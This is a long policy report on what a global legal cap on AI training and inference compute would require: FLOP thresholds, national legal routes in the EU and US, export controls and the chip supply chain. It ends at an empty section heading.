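# What International Coordination a Global Limit on AI Compute Would Need

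## What a compute cap is and why it seems to need every country

A compute cap is a legal ban on training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a stated amount of computation. "Compute" can mean either the computing work or the hardware that does it. Advocates of a cap want to stop companies and governments from building AI systems that nobody could control. The damage from such a system would spread beyond the country that built it, so they want the cap to apply everywhere. That seems to require a treaty backed by nearly every government. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, argues that it requires much less. He thinks that once the limit is law, a handful of companies could verify that developers comply.

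### Counting computation

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it. A cap needs both measures because AI systems use computation in two ways. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well against a huge body of text, images or other data. Training ends at some point, so a law can limit its total FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so a limit on speed suits it better.

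Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, a computation of about that size would take them around a billion years. He based his estimate for inference on the compute needed for one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations per token, so running it at seven tokens a second, roughly the pace of human thought, would take about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

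Developers do this work on AI chips, processors specialised for AI and sold mainly to data centres. Nvidia's H100, a common model, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. A top gaming card of 2023 ran at about a third of that speed, so a leading AI developer's advantage comes from using many chips together. One of these gaming cards would have needed about a thousand years for GPT-4's training run. Developers finish in months because they link thousands of data-centre chips with very fast connections.

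In 2025 Aguirre proposed limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference in *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The inference limit equals the peak output of 100,000 H100s. At that speed, a cluster would reach the training limit in a little under four months.

Countries could dispute even the unit of compute. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty text that counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Aguirre counts operations on 16-bit numbers. The measured performance of the same hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the machine, so two countries could agree to the same figure and enforce different limits.

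A compute cap targets hardware, even though the worry is about software, because hardware is easier to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI and compare how well a government can control each. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost and send it abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run occupies thousands of them in a building that draws enough power to be detectable. A seller can refuse to supply a customer, and an operator can measure and report how much computing a customer has used. Very few companies can make the chips. Aguirre likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

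A compute cap is convenient, but the amount of compute is only a proxy for what a system can do. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models could also pose major risks, for instance in military use. A cap set at industrial scale would not cover such models.

### Why a ban in one country can fail

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a national cap is to move to another country, and Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* concedes that this generally works against a local prohibition. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives the same reason for cooperation in its *AI Governance Day* report, which describes the risk that AI developers and the companies that rent computing to them will move to places with less oversight. Some governments may welcome them. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, treats countries as strategic players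 that use their rules to protect their own interests, as companies do.

A developer does not even have to move, because it can rent chips abroad over a network. The United States has had this problem with its export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries. The controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters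 or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them.

The US government wrote this rule to keep Chinese companies from using American technology. An American developer under a domestic cap could similarly try to rent computing power abroad. Renting was a large enough gap to need its own rule, but a single government could write one that applies to data centres in other countries because it controls exports of the chips inside them.

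International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and also recognises its claim over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to see how far the second kind of claim might extend. American companies operate 18% of these projects, but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a proxy for computing capacity. They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. Together, these figures would give the United States some legal claim over about three quarters of the world's capacity.

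That sum is very rough. The projects include planned ones, the data stop in 2024, reporting on China is thin, and the researchers could find no operator for projects making up 36% of the value. A claim is also weaker than control, because the host government could tell a data centre to keep running, and the operator would then face conflicting orders from two governments. Still, one large country acting alone could affect data centres well beyond its borders.

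A national cap could not reach a foreign company that trains on its own chips in its own country. It may hold back the developers who obey it while their rivals abroad build the dangerous system anyway. Aguirre's plan accounts for this risk. In the example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the United States begins by pausing the largest training runs, urges other countries to follow, and tells them it may lift the pause if they refuse.

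Moving, renting and being overtaken are particular cases of a more general question, which is when an AI rule needs other countries at all. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the observation that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every issue deserves it. They use four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

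- cross-border externalities, meaning harm that one country's activity does to others;
- regulatory arbitrage, meaning the movement of business to wherever the rules are laxest;
- uneven governance capacity, meaning that some states lack the people and expertise to oversee the technology;
- interoperability, meaning the need for rules and technical standards that work together across borders.

A compute cap scores high on all four. The harm that its advocates fear is global, and developers could avoid a national cap by moving to, or renting compute in, a country without one. Many states that host data centres have no agency able to audit a training run. A cloud company with sites in ten countries would need one agreed way of counting FLOP, and the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit operations suggests that such agreement can't be assumed.

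However, when Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine areas of AI policy, they reached different conclusions about the two areas closest to a compute cap. They found strong benefits from internationalising oversight of compute providers, the companies that run data centres and rent out their capacity, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution, which concerns who gets the hardware. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, recommends that governments handle the lower-scoring areas nationally or with lighter international arrangements.

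The result suggests that the coordination needed for a global cap may vary from task to task, but it does not settle how much would be needed, because a cap was not among the nine areas. Data centres are spread over many countries and serve customers in many more, so any lax host government leaves a gap in their oversight. Chips, however, are made in a few factories, and a few governments can decide where they go.

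### Aguirre's argument and its limits

Early work on the idea proposed starting with a treaty. Under Miotti's draft, states would ban all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, a threshold GPT-4 had already exceeded. They would report their large concentrations of advanced hardware and negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban. Aguirre's November 2023 essay instead proposed that one government act first and others join later, and his 2025 version keeps that order.

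Aguirre's argument rests on three premises. First, AI hardware comes through a very narrow supply chain, in which one firm makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, one firm manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few firms design them. Second, compute is countable, so auditors with good rules can check a figure in FLOP with little ambiguity. Third, chips are controllable. Manufacturers can build in security features that tie hardware to approved software, as they do in mobile phones, so that a chip works above a certain scale only with signed permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. Aguirre concludes that, once a law or executive order has set the limit, verification requires only the "involvement and cooperation of a handful of large companies". He writes that huge levels of international coordination and intrusive surveillance would be unnecessary.

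The premise about controllable chips is the most open to challenge. Aguirre holds that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of such controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic, concluding that international proposals of this kind depend on tools such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, none of which yet exists at a standard fit for governance. The two positions are compatible, because a company might well be able to lock chips against ordinary customers today, but a government that suspects a rival of cheating would want much more than a first version.

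Nvidia or any other supplier can vouch for the chips that report to it, but someone else would also have to look for the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already out of sight. It then sorts the measures in eight proposals by job. In this classification, Aguirre's plan has measures for the first two jobs but none for the third, for which other proposals include satellites, power records, informants and protection for whistleblowers.

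The argument's larger limitation is that it covers only verification, with a timeline that starts once the limit is already law. In the same chapter, Aguirre writes that at least China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, his term for AI that surpasses top human experts across the board. An international agreement must follow, with strong verification and enforcement, to assure every party that its rivals are not cheating. He doubts that outsiders could force the decision, since they have seldom kept major powers from a technology those powers badly wanted. In summary, he writes that limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

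His worked example supports this. After the American pause, US regulators would keep a register of large training runs and require manufacturers to equip their chips for remote permission. The 2023 version notes that the United States would at this stage have requested a limit but not imposed one, and would have built only the means to check it. Next, the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency and the signatories would then set the limits, which would become legally binding in the signatory countries. The binding worldwide cap would therefore come at the last step of the plan, which involves the most countries. The companies would take over much of the inspection work, but governments would still do the bargaining.

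### Three levels of coordination

The amount of bargaining needed depends on how many governments each task involves. At the lowest level, one country acts alone. The United States can do a lot at this level, since it can regulate companies on its soil and American operators abroad, and set conditions on the export of American technology.

The next level up is a small group of supplier states, the governments with legal authority over companies whose products no one else can replace. This group includes the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These states could attach the same conditions to every advanced chip and chipmaking machine their companies sell, and buyers would have to agree only to the terms of sale. The group would not have this power over a country that can make adequate chips for itself.

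A broad treaty would bind the countries that buy and host chips as well as those that make them. It could require governments to declare their hardware, admit inspectors and act against companies on their own territory, none of which a supplier country can do from outside. Miotti's draft starts with such a treaty, and Aguirre's plan builds up to one gradually.

China both makes and buys AI chips, so it does not fit neatly into this scheme, and Aguirre includes it from the first international negotiation. An agreement among China, the United States and the other chipmaking states would have few members, but it could still be harder to reach than a treaty among a hundred countries that make no chips.

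## Writing the limit into one country's law

A government can put a compute cap into its own law before any other country agrees to one. Its lawmakers have to decide whether to limit total FLOP, FLOP/s or both. They also have to decide which companies the cap covers, how much computation a developer must report, and how much is illegal.

### What to limit and whom to bind

Most of the compute rules that governments have written or proposed apply only to training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives practical reasons for this. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and outsiders can verify the amount afterwards. Very large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a rule that covers only those runs doesn't affect universities and small companies.

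A limit on training alone would leave a gap, because a developer could train a smaller model and use more computation each time it runs, for example by generating many answers to a question and keeping the best one. Aguirre's limit on FLOP/s is meant to close this gap.

His speed limit applies to each AI system, not to each company. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, he defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. A data centre that serves a million unrelated customers produces many separate series of outputs, so its owner could probably run far more than 100,000 H100s without breaking the law. The rule would be harder to apply to a company with thousands of AI agents that pass work to one another, because the company could argue that each agent is a separate system.

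Aguirre would bind the companies that create and host models, but not the people who use them. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it on rented chips. The second company would need a reliable compute figure from the first, because Aguirre's total includes both training and adaptation.

He also proposes strict liability for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so victims would not have to prove fault. All the companies responsible for such a system would share the liability. A developer could avoid these rules by giving credible estimates that its model stayed under a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The FLOP count would therefore matter even to many developers whose models stay well below the caps.

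Lawyers disagree with Aguirre about what should happen at the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is only a proxy for danger. Aguirre wants such a filter at a lower level and a hard ban above it, because a ban with a clear number is easier to verify and enforce. He would phase in the reporting duty, from quarterly good-faith estimates to cryptographic proof of the compute behind each output.

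### How high to set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from four proposals that name a limit. One is Aguirre's. The others are *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues; and a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence.

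| Proposal | Training ban above | Speed ban above | Reporting, monitoring or licensing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for later training of a finished model | not specified | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |

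The highest threshold for banning a training run is a thousand times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from whether a limit allows training runs as large as those already completed. Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because no developer had used that much by 2025, so his cap would stop further growth and leave existing models alone. MIRI's limit is a tenth of what Aguirre estimates GPT-4's training used, so nobody could legally repeat that run, which OpenAI had completed by 2023.

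A lower limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, which let developers get the same results from less compute. *The role of compute thresholds* cites an early estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, in about seven and a half years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 10^27.

Comparing only the bans exaggerates the disagreement, because the two proposals with the highest bans begin oversight at 10^25 FLOP. All four would therefore restrict a model well above GPT-4's size in some way. Miotti's position has also changed. His 2023 draft treaty banned systems above 10^24 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* would allow models up to a thousand times larger but require a licence for the biggest.

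The size of the limit determines how many companies could break the law. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. If 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, run at 40% of that peak, together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^27 FLOP.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s at peak. He estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, costing around $5 million in total, would also reach it. At 40% utilisation, the 1,000 H100s would take 79 years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only 29 days to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24. A government that chose the lower limit would have to monitor far more organisations and much smaller buildings.

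### Counting the operations

Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The usual estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. They leave out test runs and later improvements.

Aguirre's count is much broader. It starts with a single output from an AI system and includes every computation that could have changed it, a set he calls the "compute causal graph". This covers running the model, preparing its input, training it and preparing the training data. If some of the data came from another AI model, the computation behind that model counts too. The tracing stops where a human has made a significant change to the material. An auditor would include any earlier computation that could have affected the output unless there was a clear reason to think it had not.

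These rules can make a model illegal even if no single training run exceeded the limit. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^26 to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so the finished model is over the limit.

The same applies to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 2 × 10^26, the smaller model counts as having taken 1.1 × 10^27. It would be illegal even though the larger model was not. Without this rule, a developer could pass most of a large model's abilities to a new one and report only the computation used to train the new one.

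Aguirre makes an exception for failed experiments. If a developer trains several models and discards some of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones do not count toward the limit. This exception looks easy to abuse. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, let software rank them, and have an employee approve the winner. It would use nine times the legal limit but report less than the limit. An auditor could object that the software made the real choice, but they would then have to argue with the company about how carefully the employee had checked.

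The cut-off for human changes could cause a similar dispute. A company could have its staff lightly edit text written by an AI model and claim that the count should start again. Ordinary web pages also contain some text from AI models, and nobody could trace the computation behind each sentence. A workable law would need to exempt such data, and developers would have a reason to interpret the exemption broadly.

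*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, warns that any definition will encourage developers to design systems that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. It recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to the weights of the released model, unless a listed exclusion applies. It would also require developers to calculate the total twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's design. A large difference between the results would give regulators a reason to investigate.

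The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilisation. In the example of 100,000 H100s, a developer who reported 40% utilisation but achieved 50% would have used 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in the same 290 days. Utilisation also matters for a speed limit, because a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 100,000 H100s if the law counts peak speed but 250,000 if it counts the speed they achieve at 40% utilisation. A cap is workable despite these two problems, but the law would have to settle both before anyone could enforce it.

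### The European Union's threshold

The European Union already has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats a general-purpose model above this level as likely to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

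A company that meets these duties may train a model of any size. A figure of 10^25 FLOP would trigger reporting under Aguirre's plan but prohibition under the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, so the effect of a threshold depends on the legal consequence attached to it.

A cap could still start from the European rules. The EU's count of compute, like Aguirre's, includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and the Commission can change the threshold without passing a new act. But Erben and colleagues found no standard way to measure compute that works for every type of model. They also found it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand records from the cloud companies that rent out chips.

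They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it captures only the ten to twenty most advanced models, which a regulator has enough staff to examine. This purpose conflicts with that of a cap, because a regulator examining only the leading models has to raise the threshold as models grow, while a cap has to stay where it is or fall as algorithms improve.

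European lawmaking was also slow. According to Keep the Future Human, the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force.

### Legal routes in the United States

The United States has no federal limit on training compute. The most secure way to create one would be an act of Congress, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce. Developers might challenge the law as a restriction on free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A cap that ignored a model's content would probably be easier to defend than a rule about what the model may produce.

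The larger obstacle is getting Congress to act. A 2026 draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press.

A president can issue an executive order much faster, but the next president can cancel it just as fast. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In his own order of June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this review as voluntary and notes that it could miss major developers that decline to take part.

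An order that went beyond a request would need a basis in existing law, and the Supreme Court has recently made such a basis harder to find. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Six justices agreed that the act did not authorise tariffs. Three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive takes a step of great economic and political importance.

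Del Terzo (2026) argues in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the same reasoning could threaten export controls on civilian technology, because a president has no independent power to stop a private company from selling abroad. Controls on chips with clear military uses are legally safer, since the president is commander-in-chief. A presidential ban on large civilian training runs inside the United States would seem at least as open to legal challenge as the civilian export controls.

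Export controls are the strongest tool the executive already has. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 specifically to authorize them. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The weakness of these powers for a compute cap is that they apply to exports, and an American company that trains a model in the United States on its own chips may not be exporting anything.

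### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used these powers against AI models for the first time. It sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

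The dispute was over a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The government said the bypass gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

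Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Commerce gave. One was the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

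Using a model over the internet may not even be an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch".

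The government's strongest argument is that a rival could collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy of it by distillation. The essay replies that the rules already exempt a similar case. A company may release a finished program to a foreigner in the United States even though an expert could, with effort, reconstruct its source code.

On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

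The episode shows that the American government can take a leading AI model off the market in an evening. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a compute cap in the same way. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones with American staff. It also lasted less than three weeks, whereas a cap would have to survive years of lawsuits from companies with much more to lose.

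Informal pressure may have had a wider effect than the order itself. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made such requests hard to refuse.

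*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models by mid-October. Secrecy would be a serious defect in a compute cap meant for other countries to join, because foreign governments cannot copy a limit they have not seen or check that American companies are keeping to it.

### The first two steps of Aguirre's plan

Aguirre's example also begins with the American executive, which cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there.

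These categories would cover many foreign developers, though some could give up their American customers to escape the second. The third is narrower than it appears, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of the relevant chips, mostly in Taiwan. To reach most of the world's developers, the government would have to include chips designed by American companies or made with American technology.

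Because this step is a request, the president could make it without new legislation, but companies could legally refuse. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that large American developers might comply. But stopping a training run would hurt them more than delaying a launch by a few weeks, and foreign companies would have less to fear from Washington.

The second step adds obligations that would take effect within about a year. Companies operating in the United States would have to register every training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. Whoever holds the hardware would have to report the total computation it performed. Chip manufacturers that operate in the country or do business with its government would have to meet new requirements, including remote permission for clusters capable of more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

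Aguirre would impose these duties by executive order or through an existing agency. Registration has a precedent in Biden's 2023 order, although Aguirre's reporting threshold is ten times lower. The demands on manufacturers go further and could meet resistance. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the 2016 dispute in which Apple fought the FBI's demand for help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the case, so the court never decided whether the government can force a company to give such help.

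Neither step would make the cap binding. A country that did not want to wait for an international agreement could write the cap into its own law. In the United States, an act of Congress would be the safest way.

A single government can write the limit into law without any company's consent, but the law would bind only the developers and data centres within that government's jurisdiction.

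## Binding the chip suppliers and the governments they answer to

A government that caps AI compute by law can try to extend the cap abroad by having chip suppliers sell only to buyers who agree to keep to it. The terms of sale would then bind developers even in countries that had no cap.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The chip supply chain begins in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ASML is the only company that supplies these machines, and chipmakers need them to make cutting-edge AI chips.

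ASML has important suppliers of its own. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer develops the light source. A chip factory also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. Many of these come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

TSMC, in Taiwan, uses this equipment to make chips that other companies design. It earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025, and its share of AI processors is higher. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix of South Korea sold more than half of this memory in 2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron sold nearly all the rest. TSMC usually joins the processor and the memory into a single package.

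Most AI chip designs are American. Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and AMD is its main rival in chips for general sale. Google designs its own processors, TPUs, which it uses in its data centres and rents to other companies. Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

| Step | Main companies | Home | Who else could do it |
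|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Nobody |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States), on a smaller scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nobody at this scale |
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Amazon, Broadcom and many smaller companies |

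Chip design is the easiest of these steps for a new company to enter. But a new designer still needs a factory to make its chips, so a rule that binds the factories would also reach designers the government doesn't know about.

The steps in making a chip are spread across many countries. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. Each crossing gives some government a chance to demand a licence, but no government oversees them all.

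### How American law reaches foreign suppliers

The basic tool is the export licence. The United States can require one for a listed product, for a customer on its Entity List of restricted organisations, or for a particular use. It can also restrict what its citizens and companies do for foreigners. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if all the equipment is foreign.

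TSMC ships most AI chips from Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from American soil would miss them. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by applying US law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or if the equipment used to make it is such a product. Suppose TSMC uses American etching machines to make a processor in Taiwan for a customer in a third country. If the rule covers that type of chip and that destination, TSMC needs an American licence, even though the sale takes place entirely outside the United States.

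In 2020 the US government extended this rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, a major customer, that September. The government has since widened the rule several times. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American integrated circuit, counting a circuit as American if it was made with American machines. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on Earth. The same update restricted South Korean sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

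Foreign chipmakers have a strong reason to obey the US government, because they would struggle to keep their factories running if they lost access to American machines, spare parts, design software and repair engineers. The US can therefore put pressure on TSMC or Samsung without asking a court in Taiwan or South Korea for help.

A licence can also carry conditions that last after the sale. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. Tang and Tran (2026) describe the terms in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. The seller must identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, so that the United States can collect a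 25% tariff.

A compute cap could use the same method. The licence would forbid the buyer to exceed the limit and require it to report large clusters. The experts Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to attach limits on access to chips exported to overseas data centres. Checking those limits would be harder. In China, Tang and Tran write, buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and American officials have little power to investigate.

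Chip manufacturers can also check the designers. In 2024 analysts found TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had cut Huawei off four years earlier, but another customer had placed the order. The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access left manufacturers with fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A compute cap would need a similar presumption, because otherwise a buyer could order an unmonitored chip under another company's name.

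### Where allied consent is still needed

American officials have treated allied governments as necessary, even though the foreign direct product rule seems, on paper, to make them unnecessary. After the October 2022 controls, one official told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. Foreign customs officers and investigators have to catch most violations, and a supplier that resents American rules can try to redesign its products to avoid American parts.

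Before the 2026 changes, CSIS compared the legal powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States. All of these allies could put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on a national control list. The Netherlands did this for equipment in June 2023 under an EU regulation that lets member states act on public security grounds. Japan listed 23 types of equipment that year under a 1949 foreign trade law.

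Their other powers were much weaker. None had a meaningful equivalent to the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name, as the United States had. They restricted their citizens' services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction, and unlike the United States, they did not count advanced chipmaking as such a case. South Korea and Taiwan had other laws, though, that limited the help their people could give Chinese chipmakers.

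In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require individual licences for exporting several chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no rule covering goods made abroad. If a Dutch or Taiwanese compute condition relied on a simple control list, a supplier could likewise avoid it by selling from a factory in another country.

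Slow coordination also gives buyers time to stockpile before controls take effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands not until September. Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. If suppliers announced a compute cap months before enforcing it, buyers would have the same reason to hoard chips.

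Existing export-control groups would be even slower. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, can change its control lists only by consensus. Russia is a member and can therefore block changes, and adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement also forbids controls directed at a particular state, which has made it a poor fit for American policy on China.

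That last restriction would matter less for a compute cap. A cap would apply to every destination, so allied governments would not need the power to single out China. They could put large AI chips on their national lists and attach the same conditions to every sale. They would still need new rules for goods their companies make abroad.

The harder problem is whether allied governments are willing to act. CSIS notes that the Netherlands and Japan used powers they already had, so a lack of authority cannot fully explain their delay. Allied governments also have to consider retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with the United States "will not be without consequences". The United States can punish foreign companies that ignore its rules, but it cannot make foreign governments investigate violations vigorously.

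### The record of the US chip controls since 2022

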